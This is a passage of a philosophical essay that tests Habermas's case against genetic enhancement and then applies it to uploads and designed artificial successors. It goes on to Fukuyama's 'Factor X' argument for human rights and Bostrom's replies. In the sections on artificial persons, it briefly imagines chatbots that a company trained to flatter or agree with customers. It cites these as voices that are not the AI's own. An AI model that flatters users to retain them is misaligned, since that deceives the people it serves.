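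Like Sandel, Habermas keeps his view consistent by condemning some ordinary parents as well. This weakens his argument more than Sandel's, because he had called the relationship between designer and designed unprecedented. If some violin pupils have been in much the same position as a designed child, people have lived with it for a long time. Many of those pupils resented their parents, but they don't seem to have stopped regarding themselves as other people's equals.

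### Presumed consent and the case for therapy

A doctor who repairs a gene that causes a fatal childhood disease also permanently changes someone who can't be asked and who will never be able to do the same to the doctor. If this asymmetry were the only objection to enhancement, it would apply equally to therapy.

Habermas accepts therapy because the doctor can presume the patient's consent. The doctor treats the embryo as the person it will become and does what that person would agree to, and a cured patient can later confirm that the doctor was right. Since people disagree about what makes a life good, Habermas thinks we can presume consent only to the prevention of extreme evils that everyone would reject. He grants that it can be hard to tell therapy from enhancement in a particular case, but he thinks legislators can use presumed consent as a guide.

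Presumed consent might cover more than Habermas wants. He reports that the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher and others see no plausible reason why anyone would later refuse a better memory or higher intelligence, which are useful for almost any plan of life. Habermas replies that parents can't know this. A person who can't forget may suffer from it, and a very clever child may become restlessly ambitious or attract envy. Even a mild physical handicap may turn out to be an advantage.

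All this is true, but the argument requires too much certainty. Some children would have been happier without learning to read, yet we still presume that a child would want to learn. Habermas also allows that strengthening the immune system or prolonging life can be consistent with the goals of medicine, although a long life can be a misfortune too. The parents in the embryo case could fairly ask why their daughter would consent to better immunity but not to better reasoning. Habermas might answer that intelligence is closer to who she is, which is plausible but no longer concerns whether she would consent.

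Once consent can excuse a permanent and one-sided choice, most of the argument depends on what the child would probably accept. Anna's parents took a real risk, since many people have no use for musical talent, while the parents in the embryo case took a much smaller one.

### Genetic determinism and "so what?"

Several critics accuse Habermas of genetic determinism, the belief that genes fix what a person will be like. Wienmeister (2022) surveys their objections in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*. Sruthi Rothenfluch points to research in which genes and surroundings interact so variably that a child's development always includes something new. Nicolae Morar adds that psychological studies don't support the fear of emotional and social damage.

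Habermas had already denied the charge. He writes on page 53 that, however little genes determine, merely knowing that someone programmed them may change how a person relates to herself: "The change would take place in the mind." Knowing about an edit could therefore trouble Anna even if it had only a slight effect on her musical ability.

With this denial Habermas avoids bad biology, but it makes the harm harder to identify. If Anna comes to believe that she isn't the author of her life, she may just be wrong, and a friend could point out that she chose to become a vet herself, against her parents' wishes. If she is right, it must be because of something about the edit other than the power of the genes, which Habermas has ruled out. He has to show that her parents' intention diminishes her authorship even when it hardly influences what she does, and he never quite explains how it could.

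Habermas also sees that people might not be troubled at all by having been designed. On page 54 he asks why they shouldn't get used to it and say "so what?", just as they got used to the ideas of Copernicus and Darwin. He thinks it rather unlikely that anyone would stop living in her body and regard it mainly as a product. This view is more believable than his claim on page 14 that a designed person can choose only between fatalism and resentment.

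He replies that we still need a standard for judging what the parents did, whatever people come to feel about it, and that we can't rule out dissonant cases. The standard matters because people can get used to being wronged. But the mere possibility of dissonance proves little. Parents can't rule out that a son will resent his name or his baptism, yet nobody concludes that they shouldn't name him.

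### Dworkin's variations

Habermas presented these ideas at a New York colloquium led by the philosophers Ronald Dworkin and Thomas Nagel. Dworkin noticed that the example assumes that someone else carries out the edit, that the child learns of it, that she is the same person she would have been without it, and that she rejects the result. He asked what happens if these assumptions change.

If the harm comes from knowing about the edit, a daughter whose parents keep it secret is unharmed. Habermas answers that the parents would then be deceiving her as well as having designed her, and he compares this to hiding a person's parentage from her. This is a good reason against secrecy, but it doesn't explain what was wrong with the edit itself.

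Dworkin's variation on identity raises a more fundamental problem. Parents can already choose a child's sex by selecting embryos. Habermas grants that a girl can't seriously complain that she would rather have been a boy, because she has no earlier, sexless self for whom she could object. But if parents may choose something so basic without wronging her, it is hard to see why they may not choose a talent for music.

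Habermas replies that the absence of complaint doesn't prove the makers are innocent. He imagines a genetic programme that settles a person's whole biological identity, like the making of a Golem, the clay figure that comes to life in Jewish legend. Such a person would have no standpoint of her own from which to reject the design, but other people could still criticise it. He says irrevocable decisions about another person's genes are always presumptuous.

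That is a reasonable thing to say about the maker of a Golem. However, the fault now lies in the maker's presumption, and the objection no longer depends on the child's possible protest. Sandel would agree, so Habermas faces some of the same difficulties, including explaining why a modest person couldn't make such a choice for the child's good.

### Chance and choice

Dworkin also supplied Habermas with one of his main ideas. We distinguish what nature gave us from what we do with it, and Dworkin calls this line between chance and choice the backbone of our morality. He thinks people fear the design of human beings because it would shift that line. Habermas takes this to mean that genetic engineering could change the whole structure of moral experience.

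The shift would affect Carla too. If editing was available, her parents chose not to use it, and she can ask them why they left her with a talent she doesn't want. Wienmeister credits Leon-Philip Schäfer with pointing out that, as a result, the mere availability of the technology threatens everyone born afterwards. She also reports Robert Sparrow's related worry that every improvement in the technique would make earlier enhancements obsolete. Anna might then feel outdated when she compared herself with her younger brother.

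If the problem extends to Carla, parents can't avoid it by abstaining, so Habermas has a reason to look to the law. He considers whether a democratic vote could make enhancement acceptable, since the children would one day be citizens and share in the decision, but he thinks it couldn't. A law that prescribed improvements would force one idea of the good life on everybody, while a law that only permitted them would leave the parents as responsible as before.

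Dworkin himself was less alarmed. His essay appeared in German under a title that means "The False Fear of Playing God". Habermas counts him among those who think that choosing genes for a child's welfare is a matter of getting the moral answer right. On that view, moving the line between chance and choice gives parents more to answer for but doesn't end morality. Vaccination provides some precedent, since whether a child caught measles was a matter of chance until there was a vaccine. Parents who refuse it now have to justify themselves, and people argue about vaccination in moral terms.

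Habermas could say that measles is an evil everyone rejects, while a talent for music reflects the taste of particular parents. That difference is real, but it concerns whether the child would agree, and the line between chance and choice has moved in both cases.

### Nagel, McCarthy and Siep

Nagel and the philosopher Thomas McCarthy doubted that the origin of a person's genes could affect her moral standing. As Habermas reports their objection, people hold one another responsible and expect respect in return, and it shouldn't matter to this practice whether someone's genes came from a designer or from nature and her parents' choice of each other.

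Habermas agrees that other people would probably accept designed children as equals, as they have accepted test-tube babies. He fears instead that a designed person may devalue herself. But not long ago, many people born outside marriage felt inferior because of it. They were mistaken, and the remedy was to stop treating illegitimacy as shameful. If Anna doubts that she is anyone's equal, others should tell her that she is.

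The philosopher Ludwig Siep questioned what Habermas's argument could imply for embryo screening or stem cell research, the practical issues in Germany at the time. Since Habermas doesn't give the embryo an absolute right to life, Siep thought Habermas could offer only a slippery-slope argument, whose strength depends on how bad the outcome would be and how likely we are to reach it. Habermas accepts this and argues that both practices accustom people to treating embryos as material, which makes enhancement easier to accept. He may be right, but he gives little evidence for this prediction about people's habits.

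### Whose self-understanding?

Even if the prediction is correct and designed people would lose their commitment to the morality of equal respect, Habermas still has to say why we should keep that morality. He answers that life in a moral void wouldn't be worth living. He presents this as an ethical judgement, and most readers will share it.

Kavoulakos, in *Ruptured formalism*, thinks this answer departs from the restraint about the good life that Habermas had long recommended to philosophers. He argues that autonomy alone wouldn't have been enough, because someone could claim that improved people would be more autonomous, which might even make enhancement a duty. Habermas therefore needs a substantive value, and in Kavoulakos's view he passes off a historical value as one that belongs to the human species.

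The historical point seems right. For much of history, people believed that God, caste or the family trade settled the course of their lives, and they were no less human for it. But a recent value can still be worth defending, as the rejection of slavery is. Habermas could give up the claim that genetic design threatens our identity as a species and say that it threatens something good that modern people have achieved. He would then be asking us to protect a way of life, which others could weigh against what enhancement offers.

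### What later defenders keep

Wienmeister defends Habermas by separating questions about means from questions about ends. She thinks his critics treat the matter as one of cause and effect when they ask how much genes influence character. On her reading, Habermas is asking whether we want to be a species whose parents choose their children's genes. She also rejects the complaint that he ignores social influences, since he holds that human beings become persons only by talking with others.

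She acknowledges that if the argument doesn't depend on the power of genes, as her defence holds, it is hard to keep the sharp contrast between editing and education. She sees two possible responses. One brings back speculative claims about how genes affect a person's view of herself. The other gives up the contrast, and then a community that came to regard some enhancements as part of a good life, and expected its children to agree, could permit them. She therefore concludes that Habermas has no coercive argument against enhancement. This agrees with what he says on page 29 but fits poorly with page 66.

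Hockings (2024), in *What is the Habermasian Perspective on New Genetic Technologies?*, also thinks the argument from autonomy is promising, but he shifts its focus from the individual to society. He asks how the technology would change the norms by which children grow into distinct individuals, and suggests that people in future societies might form their selves in radically different ways. He considers autonomy too narrow a basis for judging the technology, and draws on Habermas's wider theories of modernity and moral discussion to recommend precaution by society as a whole.

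This helps answer Anna's "so what?" She can say it partly because she grew up among people who believe that everyone makes her own life, and learned to believe it too. Children might not learn this so easily if their parents, schools and employers all treated them as designed for something. This too is a prediction, since nobody has lived in such a society, but a legislature could take it seriously even if Anna herself has little to complain about.

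## Species ethics applied to uploads and artificial persons

Habermas's book is about embryos, but on pages 41 and 42 he briefly discusses robots and chip implants that improve people. He reports that nano-engineers imagine microscopic robots circulating in the body to stop ageing or boost the brain. He also reports that computer engineers imagine independent robots that have made flesh-and-blood humans obsolete, with software modelled on our brains and a promise of immortality. He finds "the intelligence of angels available on hard drives" a fantastic image, and on page 15 he calls speculation about superior robots adolescent.

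He doesn't decide whether these visions are feverish or serious. He takes them as examples of people treating human nature as an instrument, which he thinks would begin to change how the species understands itself. The new self-understanding would no longer fit people who run their own lives and answer for what they do.

Habermas gives very little argument for this. He says that in these visions what has grown fuses with what someone has made. But a man with a pacemaker already combines the two to a small degree, and he is as responsible for his debts as anyone. Habermas also says that the mind's achievements would be separated from "live subjectivity". That would matter if nobody experienced anything, but the uploads and successors in these cases are conscious.

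Perhaps Habermas means that believing the visions is what does harm, because people who see themselves as outdated hardware may stop holding one another responsible. Yet in the last essay of the book he argues that no scientific description can replace our view of ourselves as people who have to justify what they do. A neurologist can explain how a thief's hand closed on the money, but an owner who asks the thief why she took it wants a justification. If Habermas is right, an upload who reads her own code, much like a patient who looks at her brain scan, learns how her decisions come about but still has to make them.

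He admits that genetic engineering doesn't go as far as the robots and claims only "certain analogies". Much later, in an interview with The Nation (2025), he included a more ordinary use of artificial intelligence, in the workplace, among the developments that challenge people's understanding of themselves. To find out whether he has a real objection to uploads or artificial persons, we have to apply his argument about embryos to them.

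### An upload who chose for herself

Unlike Anna, the woman in the gradual upload is an adult who knows what the procedure involves, and the plan for her future is her own. Habermas does not object to people editing only themselves, which he compares to cosmetic surgery (p. 86).

On page 14 he is less relaxed. He asks whether it would make much difference if adults corrected their own genomes, and answers that this too would raise questions of an altogether different kind. But that passage is from an essay based on a September 2000 lecture, and he wrote the later passage more than a year afterwards, in reply to critics. Unlike the earlier passage, the later one also gives a reason, which is that a person who chose the change isn't stuck with somebody else's preferences.

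The same reasoning covers the copy upload, provided the woman survives the scan. If she doesn't, the digital twin is a new person who begins life with a marriage, a mortgage and a temperament that another woman acquired. Habermas worries about human clones on similar grounds, because a clone's older twin has already lived a life that others will take as his model. Unlike a clone, though, the digital twin remembers the earlier choices as her own, and remembers wanting the upload. Habermas sees no harm where a child adopts her parents' hopes, so he should see none here unless the twin comes to regret what happened, in which case the woman she would want to blame is already dead.

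### Whether a person needs a grown body

One premise of the argument still applies to a woman who chose for herself, namely that a person must be at home in a body she experiences as natural. According to Habermas, the body gives her a centre from which other things are near or far. It also lets her distinguish raising her arm from having somebody lift it, and without that distinction she could hardly take responsibility for anything.

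A person plausibly needs some body, and this may count against a few kinds of upload. A mind connected to forty cameras in forty cities might have no centre and might struggle to tell which events were its own actions. But an upload with a single robot body, or with a simulated body in a simulated room, could tell here from there and would know if someone pushed her.

The claim that the body must seem natural is harder to believe. A man with an artificial hip knows that a factory made it, but he still feels that he is the one walking. The woman also meets this requirement after the gradual upload, since Habermas asks only that she experience her body as natural, and it will feel as it always did.

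He could answer that she knows better. But it disturbed Anna to know what other people had wanted from her, and this woman knows only what she wanted herself.

She also keeps the uncontrolled beginning that he thinks we need in order to see ourselves as free. She was born with a combination of genes that nobody picked, and no later operation can change that.

### Whoever holds the file

Uploading does make the woman dependent on other people in a new way, because somebody may be able to pause, copy or edit her. Suppose the company that runs her computer finds her complaints expensive and makes her slightly more patient. The next time it raises its prices, she accepts them and can't tell whether she has simply mellowed. Anna's parents intervened only once, before she was born, but a company could edit the woman every month, and each edit might weaken her ability to object to the next.

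The company's power over the upload is more frightening than anything in the embryo case, but it differs from the asymmetry that troubled Habermas. He objected that a designed person can never, even in principle, change places with her designer. The upload could change places with those who control her, since she could own the computer herself or hold the files of the company's directors once they had uploaded too. Her position is more like that of a patient under anaesthetic, who is also helpless and relies on the law and the surgeon's professional conscience. If the company edits her without asking, it wrongs her, and we can say so without a theory about the species.

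Copying without permission comes closer to his concerns. If the company starts a second version of her from a ten-year-old backup, the copy is in nearly the same predicament as the clone. She soon learns that the original has already married and divorced the man she was hoping to meet again, and has given up the violin. If the company started her to do its accounts, she also has Anna's complaint, because other people decided her purpose before she had any say.

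Habermas therefore has no good reason to refuse the gradual upload, or the copy upload if the woman survives it, but he can reasonably demand that the law give her secure control over her own file before anyone operates on her.

### The complaint changes hands

Habermas writes on page 65 that up to now "only persons born, not persons made," have taken part in social interaction. A genetically edited child would still be born, and her parents would have made only a small part of her. The artificial persons in the designed succession are the extreme case of the programmed person, because engineers have made every part of them.

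Suppose the last humans decide for themselves to have few children or none, and machines succeed them. If anyone then has Habermas's complaint about being designed by someone else, it is the machines, because the humans were born in the usual way and nobody chose their talents. Habermas therefore gives a reader who recoils from the succession on humanity's behalf mainly reasons to feel sorry for the machines.

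Habermas therefore objects to how the successors come into being. His objection would apply just as much if an engineer built a single artificial person and humanity survived for another million years. But if the last humans died of old age and crows then slowly evolved into talking, responsible persons, he would have nothing to object to, because nobody designed the crows.

He quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas, who feared that the power of present planners would mean "the future bondage of the living to the dead". This exaggerates Anna's situation, since her parents are alive and she can argue with them. It would be almost literally true in the designed succession, because the successors could read the engineers' notes but couldn't ask the engineers to justify themselves.

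Still, dead designers can't dominate anyone. Habermas was worried about a society in which people live alongside the people who designed them. Once the last human has died, no living person will have designed any other, unless the successors start designing descendants of their own. Until they do, the successors could be one another's equals more easily than Anna and her parents could.

### Whether they could object to their own design

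The successors owe their existence to the design, so they run into the non-identity problem if they say it left them worse off. This doesn't defeat Habermas's objection, which concerns a person's standing among others rather than how well her life goes. A man whose parents had him only to provide a servant for their eldest son owes his life to that plan, but he may still resent the position it put him in.

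A more serious difficulty is that the successors resemble the Golem, because their makers gave them every value by which they might condemn those makers. Anna can object to her musical talent because the rest of her is independent of it. Habermas left it to other people to object on the Golem's behalf, but in the designed succession there would soon be no other people to object for the successors.

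His account of how anyone becomes a person suggests a better answer. On page 34 he says that genes only begin to make an individual, and that a self emerges as others address it and it learns to answer them. Successors could acquire standpoints of their own in the same way, by spending years in company that nobody had chosen for them. One of them might gather from a friend's remark that its unfailing patience made it dull, and wish that the engineers had given it less.

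Unlike Anna, who can't undo her edit, a mind in software could perhaps revise its own design if the engineers had left it the means, and that would remove Habermas's objection. The most completely designed persons could then be the ones least stuck with their design. The important exception is a mind that engineers have made never to want to be different, since permission to change would be worthless to it.

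In a speech of October 2001, Habermas drew on Genesis to explain what is wrong with designing one's equals. God can determine human beings without making them unfree, because he is not their peer and he determines them to be free. A technician or a computer scientist doesn't create in that way, and Habermas thought that a peer who took God's place might destroy the equal freedom among persons. He was speaking about genes, but his argument also applies well to engineers who design artificial persons. They would come closest to the creator in Genesis by giving their successors the ability to question their design and the power to revise it. His criticism would apply fully to an engineer who withheld both.

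### Dignity among those who can answer

Habermas says on page 33 that human dignity, in the strict sense, is a kind of inviolability that has meaning only among persons who respect one another, not a property that people have by nature, like intelligence or blue eyes. The moral community consists of those who can place one another under obligations. We have duties to a dog, for its own sake, but it can't remind us of them or take on any itself. A creditor can hold me to my debt, and I can hold him to the deadline he gave me.

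Nothing in Habermas's account excludes a machine. Suppose an artificial person refuses to read out a private letter because it promised the writer that it wouldn't. Someone who replies that the promise lapsed when the writer died is already treating the artificial person as a partner in an argument about what it owes. Habermas doesn't conclude that artificial persons can be such partners, but he would need a further condition to exclude them. *Discourse Ethics to the Test of ICTs* (Crosato 2024) introduces a journal issue in which Paolo Capriati uses Habermas's theory to discuss seeking an understanding with a machine.

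One possible condition for counting as our equal is that a person's yes or no must be her own. Habermas writes that moral persons assume "it is our own voice speaking and no other". This is a good reason to exclude a chatbot that a company trained to agree with everyone so as to keep its customers. But if the condition also excluded the designed successors, on the ground that they speak with their engineers' voice, it would exclude the child whose parents made her docile, who is one of the people Habermas most wanted to protect. It would be perverse to tell her that she can't be our equal because somebody has interfered with her.

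Vulnerability is another candidate. Habermas describes moral rules as a fragile shell around beings who are easily hurt, in their bodies and in their sense of who they are. In a note he quotes the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who thinks a being that was not mortal and vulnerable couldn't have our kind of dignity, just as a diamond couldn't have the beauty of a cherry tree in bloom. Artificial persons with backups on three continents would be hard to kill, but they would still be vulnerable, because they would depend on electricity, spare parts and one another's honesty, and others could delete, mock or abandon them.

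Habermas could also appeal to biology. Another of his notes quotes the philosopher Martin Seel, who says that morality must treat every member of the human species as a person, including those who can't currently live as one. Habermas mentions comatose patients. On this view, being human is enough to be treated as a person, which sensibly protects people who can't speak for themselves. It doesn't follow that being human is necessary, and an artificial person who can speak for itself doesn't need that protection.

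So Habermas should admit artificial persons, but then it is unclear what "species" means in species ethics. On page 11 he says that philosophy has to take a stand once the whole self-understanding of "language-using agents" is at stake. Membership in that group doesn't depend on biology. Human beings have been its only members so far, so he could write "species" without saying whether he meant everyone who lives by giving reasons or only creatures who are born and not designed.

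If Habermas means creatures who are born, artificial persons could have all our rights and still be unable to share our understanding of ourselves. If he means everyone who lives by giving reasons, they could share most of it, and "species" would indicate little more than who held it first. His text supports both readings, but his account of dignity fits the more inclusive one better.

Habermas does have a practical reason for wanting the members to be alike. Buchanan and his co-authors imagine groups of human beings whose genetic paths diverge until they share only their ancestors. Habermas cites this scenario because people have relied on a shared human nature to understand and recognise one another. Minds that had never been hungry or had a childhood might find us baffling, and we might be slow to believe them when they said they were hurt. This is a reason to expect trouble while humans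 and machines live together, but not to think that the machines would fail to recognise one another.

### The moral void

Moral rules can't settle whether we should go on having duties, so at the end of the main essay Habermas appeals to what life would be like without duties. He says we would lose guilt, reproach, forgiveness, solidarity, the friendliness with which civilised people handle their quarrels, and even the misery of having behaved badly. He concludes that life "in a moral void" would not be worth living (p. 73).

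Habermas describes this void as "empty even of cynicism". A man who pads his expenses and laughs at honest colleagues still knows what honesty is, but people in the void would not. In the postscript, Habermas suggests what such a society might look like when he asks why complex societies shouldn't drop norms altogether and rely on steering mechanisms, perhaps biogenetic ones. People there would do what kept the system running, and they would make no promises to keep or break.

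In his verdict on the void, Habermas appeals to a preference that he expects his readers to find in themselves. Siep calls it a "species-ethical option".

Sharing the preference doesn't commit anyone to opposing succession. The last humans would go on making promises, quarrelling and forgiving one another until they died. If their successors were moral beings, they would do the same, so nobody would ever live in the void.

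Nothing on Habermas's list explains why human beings have to be the ones who enjoy moral life, although he asks what "we" should want, so one could read him as wanting it to continue among human beings in particular. In *What Jürgen Habermas leaves behind*, an essay on his death, Müller (2026) names "friendly co-existence" as Habermas's philosophical vision. Minds made of any material could coexist in this way.

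The preference gives us a standard for judging successors, and it can persuade someone who feels no repugnance at machines. It counts against unconscious successors and may count against some happy ones. Shiller wants to leave our cruelty to one another out of our successors. Engineers who took this very seriously might produce minds that each enjoy life but fit together as smoothly as bees in a hive, so that none ever has to ask another for anything or apologise.

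The successors would be in the moral void only if they had lost the idea that they owe each other anything. Good behaviour alone would not put them there, since a saint who never breaks a promise still knows that he is bound by his promises. A designer who cared only about the successors' well-being might not notice that the idea was missing, so even a supporter of replacement can learn from Habermas here.

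### Successors whom nobody designed

The successors have much less to complain of in the undesigned succession. Habermas says in a note that the intention behind genetic enhancement is what chiefly matters, and nobody intended most of what these minds are like. They have many of their traits in the same way that Carla has her talent. The exceptions are the traits that firms wanted. A mind that a company had trained to flatter its customers might later resent that training, much as a retired tennis champion might resent the drill that began before she could refuse it.

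Habermas's distinction between the grown and the made is also harder to apply to trained systems. Developers who train a system and then have to find out what it is like seem closer to his breeder than to his carpenter, but a firm that retrains a system until it sells may not have much of the breeder's respect for it.

His fear of the void, however, fits this case fairly well. On page 94 he writes that hardly anybody wants to challenge the morality of equal respect openly, and that only the silent consequences of practices we have grown used to could overturn it. He was thinking of biotechnology, but competition between firms could have the same effect. No one would decide to create minds without obligations, but such minds might coordinate faster and cost less, and so outcompete others. The successors could live well, as the case stipulates, without holding one another responsible.

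If the successors did hold one another responsible, Habermas would have very little left to say against the succession that nobody designed. He would still object to the designed one, seriously if the engineers had made their successors unable to question or change what they are, and less seriously otherwise. He has given no reason in either case to mind that there would be no more human beings.

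## Human nature and Factor X: Fukuyama's argument

Habermas never makes it quite clear whether the "species" in species ethics is biological, but Fukuyama means the biological species. He thinks people have equal rights because of something they inherit as members of that species, and that biotechnology could alter this inheritance.

According to the study guide SuperSummary, Fukuyama defines human nature as the behaviour and characteristics typical of the human species that arise from genes rather than the environment. The ability to learn a language is therefore part of human nature, but speaking French is not. This definition leaves room for culture. In the opening chapter of *Our Posthuman Future*, Fukuyama calls human beings "by nature cultural animals", who pass on what they learn by non-genetic means and so raise children and govern themselves in many different ways.

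### Why rights need human nature

In *Natural Rights and Human History*, an essay that shares material with the book, Fukuyama considers God, nature and the decisions of a society as possible sources of rights. He sets God aside because citizens disagree about religion. If rights were only what a society declared, a foreign critic would have no answer to a country that endorsed slavery through all the proper procedures. That leaves human nature, which he thinks we can also use to judge which claims matter most. A wish for a two-week holiday can't compete with a slave's wish for freedom, because the slave's longing is deeper and more universal.

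Fukuyama leaves out a fourth source of rights, the reasons that people could give one another whatever their nature. Kant and many later philosophers tried to derive rights from such reasons. Fukuyama replies that they always rely on human nature without admitting it, as when John Rawls assumes that people dislike risk. That may be true of Rawls, but a theory can use a fact about human beings without basing rights on a shared human essence. For example, the case against torture depends on people's capacity to feel pain, which dogs also have.

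Philosophers often object, citing David Hume, that we can't derive what people ought to do from facts about what they are like. Fukuyama follows Alasdair MacIntyre in replying that our wants connect the two. In one of his examples, a man knows that he will go to jail if he sticks a knife in Smith, and he doesn't want to go to jail, so he ought not to do it. This gives the man a self-interested reason not to stab Smith, but it doesn't explain Smith's right not to be stabbed. If the man were sure that the police would never catch him, he would lose this reason, but Smith would still have that right.

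### Factor X

Fukuyama thinks that anyone who demands equal respect for people of every race, sex, culture, talent and level of wealth must believe that something more important remains once we set these differences aside, which he calls Factor X. Walker's *Notes on ‘Our Posthuman Future’, by Francis Fukuyama* quotes the main passage, from page 171. Fukuyama lists the usual candidates, including moral choice, reason, language, sociability, sentience, emotion and consciousness, and says that Factor X is "all of these qualities coming together in a human whole", rather than any one of them. On page 169 he gives some priority to the emotions. He thinks the full range of human emotions is at least as important as reason or moral choice, because our purposes and values come from what we fear, want and hope for.

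Fukuyama has a good reason not to choose a single quality. If reason alone gave people dignity, a professor might seem to have more dignity than a bus driver. But a combination of qualities is hard to use as a test, since he doesn't say how much of any one quality a person could lose and still have Factor X. The political scientist Larry Arnhart, who is sympathetic to the book, complained about this in the Claremont Review of Books. Arnhart had listed twenty natural desires, including the desires to care for children and to have social rank. Fukuyama rejected such lists as either too short and general or too specific to be universal, yet Arnhart found all twenty desires in Fukuyama's own account. Without such a list, it is hard to say whether a woman who had never felt jealous would lack Factor X.

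### The argument from equality

Fukuyama's argument about rights has roughly these steps.

1. People who differ greatly in their abilities have equal rights only because they share an essence that matters more than the differences.
2. This essence is Factor X, and it depends on the genes that human beings inherit.
3. Genetic engineering can alter those genes, and will alter them more in some people than in others.
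4. Human beings will then no longer share one essence.
5. Equal rights will therefore lose their basis.

Fukuyama introduces the argument with a letter in which Thomas Jefferson wrote that most of mankind had not been born with saddles on their backs, nor a few with boots and spurs to ride them. He takes political equality to rest on this natural fact, and asks what will happen to that equality once we can breed both kinds of people. In *Transhumanism*, a short essay for *Foreign Policy*, Fukuyama (2004) adds that the most serious political fights in American history have been about who counts as fully human. Jefferson's declaration left out women and black people. After a long struggle, advanced societies drew what Fukuyama calls a red line around the human being, and everyone inside it has equal rights.

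The third step works only if people change unequally. If everybody acquired the same new nature, they would still share an essence, though a different one from ours, and Jefferson's fact would still hold. The argument is therefore an objection to dividing the species rather than to altering it. It has little force against the parents in the embryo case as long as other parents can afford the same edit and most of them want it, but much more where only rich families or rich countries can pay.

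Fukuyama also predicts, crediting Nietzsche with the insight (p. 155), that once people accept a continuum between human and nonhuman, they will find one among humans too, and the strong will no longer feel bound to respect the weak. This is a claim about what people will come to believe, and even if it came true, the weak would still have rights that the strong would be wrong to ignore.

### Bell curves and essences

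The word "typical" causes trouble for the argument, because typical traits form a statistical distribution, which shows how common each degree of a trait is but not where the human ends and something else begins. Fukuyama knows that traits are distributed this way and uses the fact himself. According to The New Republic's *Keeping Up With the Cloneses*, he suspects that attention deficit hyperactivity disorder is "just the tail of the bell curve" of normal behaviour, and that adults drug boys whom they ought to discipline.

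The philosopher of biology David Hull went further in *On Human Nature* (1986), where he denied that species have essences. Every atom with 79 protons is gold, wherever it came from, but an animal belongs to a species because of its ancestry, much as a person belongs to a family. Members of a species can differ in almost any respect, and natural selection depends on such differences. If all humans happen to share some trait today, that is a temporary result of evolution, and Hull was uneasy about basing human rights on it. Early humans illustrate his point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* mentions a common view that fully modern behaviour developed only by about 50,000 years ago. If so, for tens of thousands of years before that, some members of our species may have lacked some of our capacity for planning and symbolic thought.

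Fukuyama can reply that politics doesn't need essences in Hull's sense, because averages are enough. Communist states expected people to care as much about mankind as about their own families, and people kept resisting. He thinks knowledge of human nature is most useful for identifying political systems that won't work, and a generalisation with many exceptions is enough for that. This is a good defence of human nature as a guide to institutions, but it doesn't support the argument from equality, which needs something that every person has rather than something true on average.

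### People who lack the faculties

Babies can't reason, people with advanced dementia may have lost language, and some people with severe disabilities will never make a moral choice. If Factor X consists of all the listed qualities together, none of these people has it. Fukuyama answers that every member of the species has "a genetic endowment that allows him or her to become a whole human being".

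This explains the moral status of the baby, and arguably that of the old woman with dementia, who still has the genes she was born with. It doesn't explain the status of a man whose genetic disorder prevented him from ever developing the capacity for reason, because he lacks the endowment itself. It would also give an embryo the same status as the infant it may become, since the two have the same genes. But Arnhart quotes Fukuyama as giving the embryo a lower moral status than an infant, so on his view the genes can't be enough for full status.

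His best answer is to count everyone born to human parents, whatever each person can do. People who drew narrower lines did terrible things to those they excluded, so we have good reason to exclude no human being. But the same rule would include genetically enhanced children, since they would also have human parents.

### Bostrom on equal rights for unequal people

Bostrom replied to the *Foreign Policy* essay the same year in *Transhumanism* (2004). He doubts that a human essence exists, but his main objection is that nothing of moral importance depends on it. We would not deny moral status to a conscious alien who could act morally just because she wasn't human. Walker raises a similar question about Neanderthals. Fukuyama could define the essence more broadly, for example as the capacity for moral agency. That would be a plausible basis for equal rights, but the usual enhancements would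 leave it intact, since people who live longer or remember more are still moral agents.

Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) distinguishes two senses of dignity. One is moral status, the right to a basic level of respect, and the other is excellence, which some people have far more of than others. Bostrom argues that posthumans, beings whose capacities greatly exceed ours, could have dignity in both senses. The people in *Brave New World* lack excellence, but he points out that their rulers deliberately stunted most of them, leaving them less capable than we are.

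Bostrom also observes that equal rights already coexist with great inequality of talent. Modern societies include people with severe disabilities and people of extraordinary ability, and their laws protect both. The tallest nine-tenths of the population could unite against the shortest tenth, but they don't. Men did not lose full status when women gained it, so he sees no reason to expect that ordinary humans would lose it if posthumans were recognised.

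Fukuyama cites no evidence that would settle this, but he has a reasonable reply. Natural talent is scattered, so brilliant parents often have ordinary children, and a rich family can't make sure that its descendants will be clever. If families could buy abilities and pass them on, society might divide into groups whose abilities hardly overlapped, which no democracy has had to deal with. Bostrom expects a continuum of variously enhanced people instead. If Fukuyama turned out to be right, we would have a strong reason to control who gets the technology, but no reason to think that people on either side of the division had lost their claim to equal rights.

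### The argument as Fukuyama put it in 2025

In *Bringing Human Nature Back In*, an August 2025 essay in the online magazine Persuasion, Fukuyama still holds that the early liberals based rights on human nature and that genetic engineering may one day change how we understand those rights. He doesn't mention Factor X. He describes liberal equality as resting on a "universal human capacity for choice", although in 2002 he denied that moral choice alone could be Factor X. He may not have changed his mind, since he is describing liberalism rather than defining the human essence. But if liberal equality rests on the capacity for choice, Bostrom's reply applies to it directly, because most enhancements would leave people just as able to choose.

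Fukuyama also tells a story that seems to support the argument from equality. In the 1920s American conservatives wanted to restrict immigration because they believed Italians, Jews and Poles were less intelligent than northern Europeans, and they cited the army's measurements of recruits' heads. According to Fukuyama, the anthropologist Franz Boas then showed that the head sizes of immigrants' children converged with those of northern Europeans once the children ate an American diet. Facts about natural equality evidently matter in politics. But if Boas had found a lasting difference, it would still have been wrong to give an Italian fewer rights than a Swede, so those rights can't have depended on his measurements.

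The essay's new material is mostly about autonomy. Fukuyama complains that liberals have come to value autonomy above all other goods, and he thinks this is why many of them resist the idea of human nature, which limits what people can choose to be. He argues that coming to terms with limits is part of human experience and that shared limits bind people into communities. This argument applies better to some limits than to others, since tuberculosis also brought families together, as old age does, and that was not a good reason to preserve it.

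Fukuyama returned to the subject in a memoir, *In the Realm of the Last Man*. The description of the book in *Francis Fukuyama's New Memoir Traces Five Decades of Political Thought*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, lists human nature among the concepts central to his work.

### The argument from goods

Fukuyama's other argument would apply even if everyone received the same enhancement. On his approach, which he calls Aristotelian, what is good for human beings depends on what they naturally desire, and their desires are too varied to reduce to pleasure or the relief of suffering. To know what a good human life is, we have to understand how these desires fit together. Someone who changes one desire without this understanding may unintentionally damage other goods.

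Fukuyama explains the danger most clearly in his *Foreign Policy* essay, where he says that our good characteristics are closely connected to our bad ones. Without violence and aggression we couldn't defend ourselves, without feelings of exclusivity we wouldn't be loyal to those close to us, and without jealousy we would never feel love. Even death helps the species adapt. Changing any key trait therefore means changing a whole package of traits, and he thinks we will never be able to predict the result.

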